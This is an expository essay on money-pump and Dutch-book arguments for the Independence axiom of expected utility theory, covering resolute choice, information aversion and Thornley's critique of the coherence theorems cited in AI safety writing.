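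The adversary can make the threat much cheaper by lowering the prize. With $1.5 million in place of $5 million, the agent would still accept the swap, which it now values at 1.012, against 1 for refusing. It would pay more than before to avoid the threat, about $35,000, because it sees that it would be running the same risk for a smaller gain. If it didn't pay, carrying out the threat would cost the adversary $40,000 on average. Gustafsson's test concerns only what the agent does when it knows that the adversary will carry out the threat, not whether he would want to.

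In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs (2020) raises a related objection to Buchak's theory, that an agent who violates the sure-thing principle can end up following a dominated strategy. The principle is the counterpart of Independence for choices whose outcomes depend on states of the world. Replying to Briggs and Pettigrew, Buchak maintains that agents who follow her rule are rational, but grants that the two critics' arguments show some of the rule's drawbacks.

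### Refusing free information

The $15,000 is also the most the agent would pay to avoid learning, before it decides on the swap, whether the ball is one of the first eleven. If it decides before anyone looks at the ball, it rejects the swap on balls 1 to 11 and keeps a prospect worth 1.000. If it is told first, it will swap on hearing that the ball is one of the eleven, which gives it the gamble, worth 0.992. It therefore declines the information when it is offered for free, and would pay to avoid it only if it were going to be told anyway.

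Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, shows that any agent who violates Independence, but whose preferences are complete and transitive, will in some situation strictly prefer not to receive free information. It was already well known that an agent who maximises expected utility never loses by receiving it. Wakker proposes that an agent following a good theory of rational choice should always welcome new information, and offers his result as an argument for Independence.

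People may avoid information because they fear bad news or want to avoid responsibility. Wakker sets these reasons aside by assuming that the information costs nothing, leaves the agent's desires as they were, and changes its beliefs only by what it says. He denies assuming that the agent will approve beforehand of what it later chooses, which would come close to assuming Independence itself. The agent only needs to foresee its choice and be unable to commit to a choice in advance. He admits that his defence may look circular, since whenever Independence fails he can say that one of these conditions must have failed. He suggests that readers might take the paper as a proposal about how to set up decision theory.

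Buchak had already accepted the consequence. *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) argues that looking for more evidence before deciding is sometimes not a rational means to one's ends. This happens when the risk that the evidence will mislead outweighs the gain if it doesn't. If the ball is ball 1, the news that it is one of the first eleven misleads the agent with the million, who gives up $1 million for nothing as a result. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) go further and argue that, if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs.

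Whether this counts against the rule depends on how one regards the agent's later self. If that self will do something the agent now thinks unwise, the agent has a good reason to keep it from learning the facts. The refusal is a loss for an agent that would have liked to have the facts and still keep its million. Wakker's result makes this loss easier to recognise, but the loss comes from the same choice as the pump, so someone who finds the $15,000 payment reasonable will probably not mind the refusal either.

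### Switching and switching back

A myopic agent with the same preferences loses money in another way. For this to work, the agent has to start with the gamble, which pays nothing on ball 1, $5 million on balls 2 to 11 and $1 million on the rest. Before the draw, the adversary offers $990,000 for the gamble. The agent values the money at 0.995 and the gamble at 0.992, so it sells. The adversary then draws a ball. If it is one of the first eleven, he offers to swap the $990,000 for a ticket that pays $1.5 million unless ball 1 was drawn. The agent values the ticket at 1.012, so it accepts.

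| Ball | Agent started with | Agent ends with | Adversary gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $5M | $1.5M | $3.5M |
| 12–100 | $1M | $0.99M | $10,000 |

The agent pays to get rid of the risk and then pays to take it back. If the ball is higher than 11, the agent makes only the first payment. The adversary can't lose and usually gains. A sophisticated agent would anticipate this. It would value the final result of selling at 0.977, less than the 0.992 it already has, and keep the gamble.

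Stuart Armstrong's forum essay *Money pumping* proves a theorem about this procedure. He calls a pump weak if it leaves the agent with what it would have had without trading, minus a fee, though some lotteries may have been drawn along the way. An agent with complete, continuous and transitive preferences is immune to weak pumps exactly when its preferences also satisfy Independence. The proof uses an equivalent axiom, which says that if a lottery between A and C is better than a lottery with the same probabilities between B and D, then A is better than B or C is better than D. Before the draw, an agent that violates this axiom will sign a contract to receive A if it would have won B, and C if it would have won D. After the draw, it will be willing to trade back.

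The theorem applies to agents that accept any offer better than what they hold. Armstrong points out that an agent could look ahead to the money pump and compensate for it, and so behave as if it satisfied Independence. But looking ahead doesn't always protect an agent, since it is what makes the agent with the sure million lose money.

Economists had argued informally for years that anyone who violated Independence could be made to "make book against himself", but apparently nobody had written the argument down. Green (1987), in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, worked out how much of it is true. He assumes that the agent ranks all distributions of wealth, that the ranking is continuous, and that the agent always prefers a distribution that gives it better chances of more money. An outsider who knows the ranking can arrange the risks in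 stages and offer a swap at each stage. The agent accepts any swap that is at least as good as what it holds.

Green proves that if the agent violates Independence, there is some risky starting position from which the outsider sometimes gains and never loses. The outsider must be able to see how the agent's original risk turns out, as the adversary above sees the ball. If he can't, he can still leave the agent with a worse distribution of wealth, but he sometimes loses.

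The result is weaker when the agent starts with a sure sum, because the outsider can then lead it to a worse distribution only if it sometimes prefers a lottery between two prospects to either prospect alone. An optimist with r(p) = √p who values every pound equally does this. Suppose it has £57, and the outsider offers to exchange that for a ticket that pays £50 if a coin lands heads and gives a one-in-four chance of £100 if it lands tails. The ticket has a 5/8 chance of paying at least £50 and a 1/8 chance of paying £100, so the optimist values it at 50 × √(5/8) + 50 × √(1/8), or about £57.20, and accepts. If the coin lands heads, it gets £50. If the coin lands tails, it values the one-in-four chance of £100 at √(1/4) × 100 = £50 and will sell it for £50.01, so it loses about £7 either way.

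An agent with r(p) = p² never prefers a lottery between two prospects to each of them, because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. If it is myopic and starts with a sure million, Green's outsider can't lead it to anything worse. But a sophisticated agent that starts with the same million pays $15,000. Green's result doesn't cover this payment, because he considers only offers that the agent accepts for their own sake, and the sophisticated agent pays to stop itself from accepting such an offer. He concludes that his results are a strong argument against preferences like the optimist's, but only qualified support for Independence.

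### A coin toss that covers both choices

An agent could make both Allais choices and still escape the Independence pump if it were indifferent between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, because the adversary couldn't count on it to accept the swap. Gustafsson has another pump for such agents, the Constant-Outcomes Money Pump, which uses the two Allais choices themselves. The adversary tosses a fair coin to decide which of two positions the agent holds, offers the swap, and then draws the ball.

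| Coin | Agent holds | Agent would swap it for |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 11% chance of $1M | 10% chance of $5M |
| Tails | 10% chance of $5M, 89% chance of $1M | $1M for certain |

The agent would accept either swap, since these are the Allais choices again. Say that each swap costs it $10,000 out of any prize it wins. Before the toss, the middle column as a whole gives it a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. The right-hand column gives it exactly the same chances. The swaps therefore can't improve its position as seen from before the toss, and they will cost it $10,000 if it wins anything. If the adversary offers to go away for $5,000 out of any prize, the agent agrees. It could have kept what it had for free by refusing everything. (Gustafsson's own fees make every outcome slightly worse, including the outcomes in which this agent wins nothing.)

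This adversary doesn't need to make threats that would cost him money to carry out. If the agent doesn't pay at the start, the adversary's average loss when the coin lands heads equals his average gain when it lands tails, and he also collects his fees.

The argument needs a dominance principle as well as backward induction and preferences that survive a small fee. If the outcomes of two prospects can be paired so that the two outcomes in each pair are equally likely and one prospect's outcome is always slightly worse, the agent must prefer the other prospect. Even a very cautious agent can accept this, because the principle doesn't specify how to trade a risk against a gain. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, observes that Buchak accepts a stronger principle. That paper gives an earlier version of the argument,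 which has no payment at the start and generalises one that Howard Raiffa gave in 1968. In this earlier version, the agent accepts the swap however the coin lands, and so carries out a plan that it likes less than always refusing.

The pump also works against a pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a ticket that pays $100 on red to one that pays $100 on black, because they know the chance of red. But they also prefer a ticket that pays on black or yellow to one that pays on red or yellow, because they know that 60 balls are black or yellow. The two tickets in each pair pay the same on yellow, so an agent that satisfies Independence can't reverse its preference in this way. An agent that follows Buchak's rule and thinks black and red equally likely is indifferent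 in both choices. The reversal requires a rule that gives less weight to events whose probability is unknown.

Suppose the coin gives such a person the red-or-yellow ticket on heads and the black ticket on tails. On heads they would pay a little to swap for black-or-yellow, and on tails they would pay a little to swap for red. Before the toss, though, they have an even chance of $100 whichever ball is drawn, with or without the swaps. If the ball is red, for example, the original tickets win on heads and the new ones win on tails. The unknown probabilities therefore don't matter to them before the toss, but will matter again once the coin lands. So they will pay a smaller amount before the toss to avoid paying for a swap after it.

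### Trades that lose money only together

All these pumps unfold over time, but *Dutch books* (Diecidue and Wakker, 2002) defines a kind of exploitation that happens all at once. A book, in this sense, is a list of preferences that would make the agent lose in every state of the world if it made all the corresponding trades together. The paper builds on the work of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who used such books in the 1930s to argue that degrees of belief must be probabilities.

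One of their examples is a roulette player who prefers any $1 bet on a single number to no bet. The wheel has 37 numbers, and a winning bet makes a profit of $35. Someone who bets on all 37 numbers wins $35 on one bet and loses $1 on each of the other 36, so they lose $1 overall whichever number comes up. A rank-dependent rule allows the player's preference if it gives each number a weight of more than 1/36.

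An adversary can also make a sure profit from a cautious agent by buying bets from it. Suppose an agent has one ticket that pays $20 if a coin lands heads and another that pays $20 if the same coin lands tails. It gives each win a weight below 0.45, so it would sell either ticket on its own for $9. If it sold both, it would have $18 instead of a certain $20. If r(p) = p² and every dollar is worth the same to the agent, it would accept as little as $5 for each ticket.

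Diecidue and Wakker construct a similar Dutch book against Ellsberg's choices. The agent prefers $1 on black from an urn with a known half-and-half mixture to slightly more than $1 on black from an urn with an unknown mixture, and likewise for red. If it acts on both preferences, it trades a sure payoff of slightly more than $1 for a sure $1.

But an agent that considers everything it owns won't sell the first ticket. The two tickets together guarantee it $20, whereas selling one for $9 would leave it with $9 and a 50% chance of $20 more, a combination it values at less than $18. The adversary can profit only from an agent that judges each trade as though it had no other risks. Such an agent can be exploited even if it maximizes expected utility, because curved utility may also lead it to sell each ticket for $9. Diecidue and Wakker avoid the problem by assuming that payments are measured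 in utility, which they consider reasonable for small stakes.

Under this assumption, and if the agent ranks all gambles and has a fair price for each, they prove that no book is possible exactly when the agent maximises expected value with some set of probabilities. They then weaken the requirement to rule out only books made from comonotonic gambles. A set of gambles is comonotonic if, whenever one gamble pays more in state A than in state B, no other gamble in the set pays less in A than in B, so none of them can hedge another. The agents who meet this weaker requirement are exactly the rank-dependent ones. Diecidue and Wakker think it can be reasonable to allow the other books, because hedging changes how risky a gamble is. Even so, they regard rank-dependent theories mainly as descriptions of how people choose, not as advice.

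### How much the adversary can take

The pumps that unfold over time need a lottery to be drawn along the way. Armstrong calls a pump strong if it returns the agent to exactly what it held, minus a fee, before any lottery is drawn, and he shows that such a pump requires intransitive preferences. An adversary facing a transitive agent that violates Independence therefore has to wait for another lottery to be drawn before repeating the pump.

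The adversary can offer another draw. For the agent with the sure million, only the ratios between the sums matter. If it never expects the next round and the adversary scales down the prizes in proportion to the agent's remaining wealth, it will pay up to 1.5% of its wealth each time, or about 14% over ten rounds. If it knows about all the rounds from the start, it will consider the later ones when deciding whether to pay in the first.

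The adversary can also get much more than $15,000 from a single draw if he chooses different odds. Suppose he tosses a coin and, on heads, offers to swap the agent's million for an even chance of $17 million. The agent would accept, since 0.5² × √17 = 1.031. Before the toss, it therefore faces a 25% chance of $17 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 25% chance of nothing. It values that at 0.758, the same as a certain $574,000, so it would pay the adversary up to $426,000 not to toss the coin. The adversary must be prepared to lose $3.75 million on average if the agent refuses to pay.

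If the adversary threatens to swap the agent's million for a chance at a single prize, he can't get as much as $750,000 from one draw, whatever the odds and the prize. He gets close to $750,000 only when the chance is tiny and the prize is enormous.

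## Avoiding the pump by keeping to a plan

The agent with the sure million pays up to $15,000 because it knows that it will later break the plan it now likes best. If it could rely on itself to refuse the swap, it would pay nothing. A 1988 theorem by the economist Peter Hammond shows how much of the case for Independence depends on assuming that a rational agent can't keep to a plan in this way.

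### Two premises that give Independence

Hammond considers rules that specify the acceptable options at every choice point of every finite decision tree. His argument has two main premises. The first is that an agent that makes its choices one at a time should end up with what it would have chosen if it had picked a complete plan at the start. The second is that what an agent does at a choice point should depend only on what can still happen.

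Suppose the agent gets Z with probability 1−p and otherwise chooses between X and Y. Planning to choose X gives it the prospect pX + (1−p)Z, and planning to choose Y gives it pY + (1−p)Z. By the first premise, it may choose X exactly when it likes the first prospect at least as well as the second. By the second premise, Z no longer matters once the agent has missed it, so it may choose X exactly when it likes X at least as well as Y. The agent must therefore rank the two prospects the same way it ranks X and Y, whatever Z is, as Independence requires.

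Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives a plain-language summary of the theorem, which an AI model wrote and Hammond approved. Two further assumptions are that the rule covers every finite tree, so that any X, Y and Z can appear in one, and that it always names at least one acceptable option. The agent then behaves as if it had a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies Independence. If small changes in the odds never abruptly make an acceptable option unacceptable, it also maximises expected utility. (The labels are confusing. Hammond calls the first premise consequentialism, but many later writers use that word for the second.)

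The two premises conflict in the Allais choices. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) describes a version in which the agent chooses only after learning whether the ball is one of the eleven that matter. If it is, both problems become a choice between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, so an agent that looks only ahead must choose the same way in both. The agent with r(p) = p² gambles both times, against its plan in the first problem, while Thoma's character Rory takes the million both times, against his plan in the second.

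An agent that violates Independence has to give up one of the premises. The sophisticated agent gives up the first and gets pumped. If an agent instead gives up the second, and ranks every souring below the original, no adversary can pump it. Refusing every offer is one of the plans it considers at the start, so it never picks a plan that leads to a souring of what it would get by refusing, and it carries out the plan it picks.

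### Two ways to give up the second premise

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the idea of resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. He thinks an agent's present self can reach a cooperative arrangement with its later selves. A later self then keeps to the plan, even if it would prefer something else when considering only future outcomes.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, changes the later preferences themselves. In his example, a mother has one treat for two children, Abbie and Ben, and prefers tossing a coin to simply giving Abbie the treat. If Abbie wins the toss, Ben might point to this preference and ask his mother to toss again. She can reply that he has had his chance, because she still takes into account the risk he ran of losing. In general, Machina's agent ranks its remaining options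 as parts of the whole prospect it started with, including the outcomes that chance has ruled out.

The table applies both proposals to the agent with the sure million.

| Agent | Pays before the draw | Value of keeping the million after a low ball | Value of swapping | Choice after a low ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | Up to $15,000 | 1 | 1.848 | Would swap |
| McClennen's | Nothing | 1 | 1.848 | Keeps the million |
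| Machina's | Nothing | 1.000 | 0.992 | Keeps the million |

McClennen's agent turns down a gamble that, at that moment, it values as highly as $3.4 million for certain. Machina's agent isn't tempted by the gamble, because it still counts the 89 balls that chance has ruled out. But it can't decide unless it remembers what those balls would have paid. If they would have paid nothing, it would value the swap at 0.022 and the million at 0.012, and so would swap. It's also unclear how far back it should count past risks, since every agent has already survived many.

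McClennen's agent needs much more resolution in some cases than in others. The adversary who tosses a coin and offers an even chance of $17 million if it lands heads can get up to $426,000 from a sophisticated agent. A resolute agent keeps that money, but after heads it has to turn down a gamble it values at only $1,062,500 to keep its million. In the example with the balls, it protects $15,000 by later turning down something it values at $2.4 million more than what it has.

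### Gustafsson's objections

Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent might keep to its plan, and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments.

On the most direct account, the agent would rather swap but acts against that preference because it planned to refuse. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the preference already takes in everything the agent cares about. A defender might say that the agent is better off following the plan than if it had never made one. Gustafsson replies that this was a reason to make the plan, but once the agent knows the ball is low, the alternative to following the plan is to swap, which the agent prefers.

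Thoma replies that decision theorists fail to distinguish two standards for judging whether a choice serves an agent's ends: the agent's preferences between the options, and its more basic desires, such as the desire for money. If preferences are the standard, she agrees that the usual arguments for acting against them fail. But she argues that the money-pump argument then fails too, since being pumped is bad because the agent loses something it desires. If desires are the standard, acting against a preference can be rational, since the preference may misrepresent those desires. She finds no standard that requires both of Hammond's premises. On her view, the axioms bind only agents who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across situations.

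This helps the candidate with the dean's three contracts more than it helps the agent with the million. The candidate desires money, and refusing all three offers saves them $20. But a desire for money doesn't settle how much risk to take to get more of it, so after a low ball, the agent's desire for money is consistent with either refusing or accepting the swap.

In Gustafsson's second account, the agent revises its preferences when it makes the plan, so that it later wants to refuse. He objects that having to give up preferences to escape exploitation counts against them. He also treats the revision as an extra option that the original tree doesn't contain. If we add it to the tree, we can attach a cost to it, and when that cost is higher than the adversary's fee, the agent will pay the fee. Thoma considers an agent that revises its preferences only while the adversary is around. This may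 be reasonable if the agent's desires permit more than one ranking. Gustafsson can't accept this, because he assumes that preferences which force an agent into irrationality in one possible situation are irrational in all of them.

Or the plan might bind the agent, so that it can no longer accept the swap. Gustafsson replies that people who make plans can still break them. If an agent can bind itself, for example by signing a contract with a heavy penalty, that contract belongs in the decision tree, and it too may cost more than it saves. This is a good answer for someone defending the axioms, but it doesn't help the adversary much, because a sophisticated agent that can sign such a contract cheaply should do so. It would pay up to $15,000 for one, and that money could go to a lawyer instead of the adversary.

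The fourth account keeps the agent's ordinary preferences and adds a second-order preference to be steadfast. Gustafsson objects that if this preference is strong enough to determine what the agent does, it belongs among the overall preferences to which the axioms apply. That leads to the fifth account, in which outcomes include whether the agent kept to its plan. "A million, having kept to the plan" can then be better than the swap, even if a million alone is worse.

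Here Gustafsson again appeals to limits on what an agent may rationally care about. He argues that having decided to do something is no reason to do it if the reasons for the decision no longer apply. He adds that the candidate who planned to keep contract A preferred C to A even while making the plan, so the plan never reflected a preference for choosing A over C.

That last point doesn't carry over to the agent with the million. Before the draw, it prefers to refuse the swap if a low ball comes up, by 1.000 to 0.992, because of how the swap would affect its whole prospect. A defender can say that after the draw the agent still cares about that effect, and not about the plan for its own sake. This is close to Machina's view. Gustafsson could reply that after a low ball the old prospect no longer exists. But if outcomes may include the risks the agent has run, the agent can satisfy Independence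 after all. Hammond would expect this, since he requires anything that ought to affect a decision to count as part of its consequences.

The sixth account, the conservative approach, is the least demanding. The agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. The agent with the million prefers to deviate, so it would still lose $15,000. The approach matters for agents with incomplete preferences, which may prefer neither keeping to the plan nor deviating. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in deviating from a plan that one doesn't prefer to follow. This rebuts the claim that rationality requires keeping to the plan, but an agent can still keep to it as a policy, without ever acting against a preference.

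### Whether the past still matters

Gustafsson's case against resoluteness rests on the claim that a plan gives an agent no reason to act once the situation it was made for has passed. *On The Independence Axiom* quotes an opposing view from Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents. He thinks every argument for expected utility he knows of assumes or implies that once an agent observes something, it stops caring about the possible worlds where the observation went differently. He thinks this is a mistake.

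It's hard to see how to settle this without begging the question. Hammond's argument shows that an agent can both look only ahead and always end up where its best plan would have taken it if and only if it satisfies Independence. Someone who cares about how the branches of a gamble fit together therefore has a reason, unrelated to avoiding exploitation, to reject the second premise. Gustafsson's pump shows what that person would lose by looking only ahead, but the second premise still needs a separate defence.

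Resolute choice is awkward, though, because, as one commenter on the forum essay points out, it needs a special moment at which the agent fixes its strategy. An agent that hears about the swap before the draw plans to refuse it. If it first hears about the swap after learning that the ball is low, its best plan is to accept. Two agents with the same million, desires and offer could therefore choose differently because the adversary told only one of them about the swap before the draw. Ordinary life, unlike a puzzle's decision tree, has no obvious first node at which to fix a strategy.

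### Getting later selves to cooperate

An agent willing to keep to a plan still has to find a good one. In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jaffray (2013) looks for methods a computer could use to advise people who don't maximise expected utility. He treats the person at each choice point as a separate self with its own ranking of the remaining options.

His main example uses Ellsberg's urn, where only the chance of red is known. With small sums filled in, the example starts with a coin toss. After heads, the agent can choose a bet that pays £100 on red, or £2 for certain plus a bet that pays £100 on black. After tails, it can choose the same bet on red, or £2 for certain plus a bet that pays £100 on yellow. Suppose the agent dislikes unknown probabilities enough to give up the £2 and bet on red after either result.

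Before the toss, the agent can instead choose a different ticket that pays £1 for certain, plus £100 if the result is heads and black or tails and yellow. The coin makes the chance of winning the £100 exactly one in three, the same as for a bet on red, so a sophisticated agent takes this ticket for the extra £1. Yet it could have waited, bet on black after heads and on yellow after tails, and been £1 better off whatever happened. It doesn't wait because it knows that it would bet on red after the toss.

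In game theory, sophisticated choice is how these selves would act if each pursued its own interests and expected the others to do the same. Jaffray argues that they may cooperate instead, since they share many interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. But cooperation makes planning harder. An agent that maximises expected utility can use backward induction, settling each choice once and then discarding the alternatives. If the right choice in one branch depends on what other branches contain, backward induction fails. The obvious alternative is to compare complete plans, but these can be very numerous. A tree with four rounds, each a coin toss followed by a yes-or-no choice, has 170 choice points and more than a billion plans.

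Jaffray's simplest shortcut rules out every option that isn't part of an undominated plan. To find undominated plans, the agent assigns various sets of probabilities to the states and maximises expected money under each, which it can do by backward induction. It then makes a sophisticated choice among the options that appear in these plans. An agent using this method never pays to return to a position it has already been in or to avoid information.

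The agent with the million would no longer pay the $15,000, because refusing everything leaves it with more money whichever ball comes up. But an undominated plan includes accepting the swap, so the agent would still accept after a low ball and end up with the gamble it ranked below the million at the start. The adversary would get no fee and would have to supply the prize. Jaffray also constructs a tree in which the agent combines pieces of different undominated plans and ends up with a dominated one.

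A stronger method has the selves choose only among complete continuations of the undominated plans the agent has found. The result is always undominated, though it may not be the plan the agent likes best, because the method examines only a few of them. The later selves may also have to accept options they like much less. Jaffray thinks it unrealistic to expect this without limit, so he considers selves that will give up value only up to a fixed limit. Their cooperation can fail if every candidate plan requires at least one self to exceed that limit. The later self would have to give up 0.031 units of value to stop the threat of a $17 million prize, and 0.848 units for the $5 million swap.

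### Maximising growth as a kind of resolution

*On The Independence Axiom* claims that the growth-maximisers of ergodicity economics, Peters and Gell-Mann's approach to gambles, are resolute without effort. It argues that such an agent evaluates its whole series of bets at once and then carries out its strategy. A commenter raised Gustafsson's objection that a resolute agent must either act against its preferences or change them. The essay's author replied that the growth-maximiser does neither, because it always has the same preference about the whole course of its wealth.

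Another commenter pointed out a weakness in this argument, which is that any agent that follows through on its plans can say that it sticks to them, including one that satisfies Independence. To show that growth-maximisers are resolute, the essay would need a case where they follow their plan even though looking only ahead would lead them away from it, and it doesn't give one.

In the central case, repeated bets of a share of one's wealth, the agent certainly doesn't need to keep to a plan to avoid the pump. With the coin that gains 50% or loses 40% of the stake, the growth-maximiser plans to stake a quarter of its wealth on every toss. An agent that forgot the past and planned afresh after any run of wins and losses would also stake a quarter. The logarithm of final wealth is the logarithm of current wealth plus a sum of terms for the tosses still to come, so past results don't affect the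 best share to stake. The rule here is expected utility with logarithmic utility, which avoids the pump because it satisfies Independence.

The rule differs from a logarithm when gains and losses are fixed sums. Suppose a bet wins £500 or loses £400 on a fair coin, and the agent can repeat it for the same stakes. The growth-maximiser accepts at any level of wealth because the bet gains £50 a round on average. An agent that maximises expected log wealth refuses until it has more than £2,000. Above that, the two agree, as they do about any favourable bet that is small enough compared with their wealth. A commenter who made this point thinks the logarithm serves growth better where the two disagree, since someone with £1,000 who always accepts is bankrupt after losing the first three rounds. The author replies that other dynamics require other functions, some very different from a logarithm.

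If the dynamics never change, though, the utility function doesn't either, and a growth-maximiser that always faces fixed sums is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with a linear utility function. The difficulty arises when one agent has to compare the two kinds of process. For an agent with £1,000, a single bet that wins £500 or loses £400 gives the same prospect as one that wins 50% or loses 40%, but a growth-maximiser accepts the first and refuses the second. So the rule isn't yet a ranking of prospects over wealth, and Independence doesn't strictly apply to it. We could count the dynamics as part of the outcome, but one commenter objects that the rule would then violate Completeness, because no single function handles both kinds of bet. The author says to use a different function for each. But one function then measures growth in pounds per round and the other in percentages per round,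 and the agent still needs a way to compare them.

The author's best example mixes proportional and fixed bets. A coin toss decides whether an agent with £1,000 will go on to a series of proportional bets or be offered the single bet of £500 against £400. According to the author, the possibility of proportional bets makes the whole process multiplicative, so before the toss the agent uses the logarithm and plans to refuse the single bet. If the toss then rules out the proportional bets, only fixed sums remain, and the agent should accept the single bet under the linear function.

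The commenter asked for this case, and the agent in it is open to the same pump as the agent with the million. If it knows that it will switch to the linear function, it will pay up to about £26 before the toss to avoid an offer it could decline. It can save the £26 by using the logarithm for the rest of the tree. But it then has to refuse a bet because of proportional bets it can no longer make, even though the rule was meant to fit the function to the dynamics the agent actually faces.

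## What the coherence theorems prove, and the gap left by incomplete preferences

Every money-pump argument needs a premise that someone can reject, usually that a rational agent considers only what can still happen. A mathematical theorem would be harder to reject. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", which they say prove that any agent that doesn't behave like an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies. They infer that a very capable AI system would maximise expected utility, since it presumably wouldn't follow such strategies. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the results they cite and argued that none of them proves the claim about dominated strategies.

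### What goes in and what comes out

Four of the results matter most.

| Result | What it assumes | What follows | Where exploitation comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Preferences over prospects with known probabilities satisfy the four axioms | A utility function whose expectation the agent maximises | Nowhere |
| Savage's theorem | Preferences over acts satisfy a similar but longer list of axioms | A utility function and a set of probabilities for the agent | Nowhere |
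| Dutch book theorem | The agent buys and sells bets at prices equal to its degrees of belief | Some set of bets loses money in every state exactly when those degrees of belief break the laws of probability | In the conclusion, but only about beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | A number measures how well each policy does in each state, and the agent can pick a policy by lot | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | In the conclusion, as domination |

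The first two are representation theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, whereas the statistician Leonard Savage, in his 1954 theorem, derives them from the agent's preferences over acts. An act specifies what the agent gets in each state of the world. Savage's axioms include Completeness, Transitivity and the sure-thing principle. Neither theorem involves an adversary, an offer or a loss, so we can't infer from either whether an agent that violates an axiom will lose money.

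The Dutch book theorem does involve an adversary. Suppose an agent believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.5 that it won't. It will pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 50p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells it both tickets collects £1.10 and pays out £1 whether or not it rains. A companion result shows that agents can be exploited in a similar way if they revise their beliefs wrongly when they learn something. But an agent can have impeccable beliefs and still violate Independence. The agent with r(p) = p², for example, knows exactly how likely each ball is to be drawn. Because of how it weighs risks, it won't trade at prices equal to its degrees of belief, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

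Diecidue and Wakker's version comes closer to what the AI safety writers want, since it derives expected value maximisation from the absence of a Dutch book. But it assumes Completeness.

The complete class theorem goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. Suppose someone is planning a party. Holding it indoors has a utility of 10 if it rains and 0 if it's sunny, holding it in the garden has 0 and 10, and hiring a marquee has 4 either way. Tossing a coin between indoors and the garden has an expected utility of 5 in either weather, so the marquee is dominated. The marquee is also never the best choice, whatever the probability of rain. If rain is at least as likely as sun, indoors has an expected utility of at least 5, and otherwise the garden has more than 5. The theorem shows that, with finitely many states, observations and actions, an option is dominated in this way exactly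 when no probabilities make it a best choice. If the marquee had a utility of 6, it wouldn't be dominated, and it would be the best choice when rain and sun were equally likely.

The argument assumes that the planner values the coin toss at its expected utility. With r(p) = p², an even chance of 10 is worth only 2.5, so the planner prefers the marquee whether it rains or is sunny. The theorem still classes this choice as dominated, because it averages over the coin. In effect, the theorem assumes that an agent maximises expected utility when it knows the probabilities, and shows that the agent should treat unknown probabilities the same way. It therefore gives no argument against an agent that violates Independence.

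### Thornley's argument

Thornley's own objection to the complete class theorem is that it assumes complete and transitive preferences, because it uses a single number to measure how good each result is. The representation theorems assume completeness, transitivity and other axioms, and the Dutch book theorems constrain only beliefs. So none of these theorems shows that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility must follow dominated strategies.

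Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper on self-improving AI by Steve Omohundro, who claimed to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. He finds that Omohundro overlooked Completeness and Continuity. For choices under risk, Omohundro offered a simpler variant of Green's argument about making book against oneself, but Green assumes every axiom except Independence.

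Money-pump arguments do start from exploitation, but Thornley denies that their conclusions are theorems, because the arguments rest on substantive premises that may be false. The arguments also don't cover every axiom, since Gustafsson describes his own argument for Continuity as only almost a money-pump argument.

One critic replied that every theorem has the form "suppose X, then Y", and offered a small one about money pumps. For every pair of possible worlds, let the agent name the sum it would pay to move from the first to the second, or a negative sum if someone would have to pay it to move. Suppose no round trip costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand money to go from 3 back to 1. Otherwise it would lose money on the round trip.

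Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it proves only that the agent's preferences don't go in a circle. It involves no probabilities, so nothing about expectations follows from it. It also assumes Completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. The critic accepted that no theorem derives expected utility from "no dominated strategies" alone. They still disagreed about whether people who had left out Completeness had made an error or had merely summarised a theorem in plain English. But if Completeness has to be assumed, it matters a great deal whether an adversary can exploit an agent that violates it.

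### Options that an agent can't rank

An agent that has to choose between two options will choose one of them, even if its preferences violate Completeness. It can lack a preference between the options in two ways. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option will make it prefer that option. If it has what Thornley and Gustafsson call a preferential gap, which violates Completeness, some small improvements will still leave it without a preference.

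Suppose an agent judges jobs by pay and enjoyment, and thinks only that pay should count for between 40% and 60% of the total. It prefers one job to another if the first scores higher on every weighting in that range. Job A pays well and job B is fun. A− is job A with slightly lower pay, A−− has lower pay still, and B− is job B with slightly lower pay.

| Job | Pay | Enjoyment | Score if pay counts for 60% | Score if pay counts for 40% |
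|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| A− | 8.5 | 3 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| A−− | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| B− | 2.5 | 9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |

The agent prefers A to A− and A− to A−−, and it prefers B to B−. But it can't rank any version of A against any version of B, because every A job is better than every B job if pay counts for 60%, and worse if pay counts for 40%.

Using several utility functions at once is a natural way to violate Completeness. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau drops Completeness from a standard set of axioms for expected utility and shows that a set of expected utilities, rather than just one, then represents the agent's preferences.

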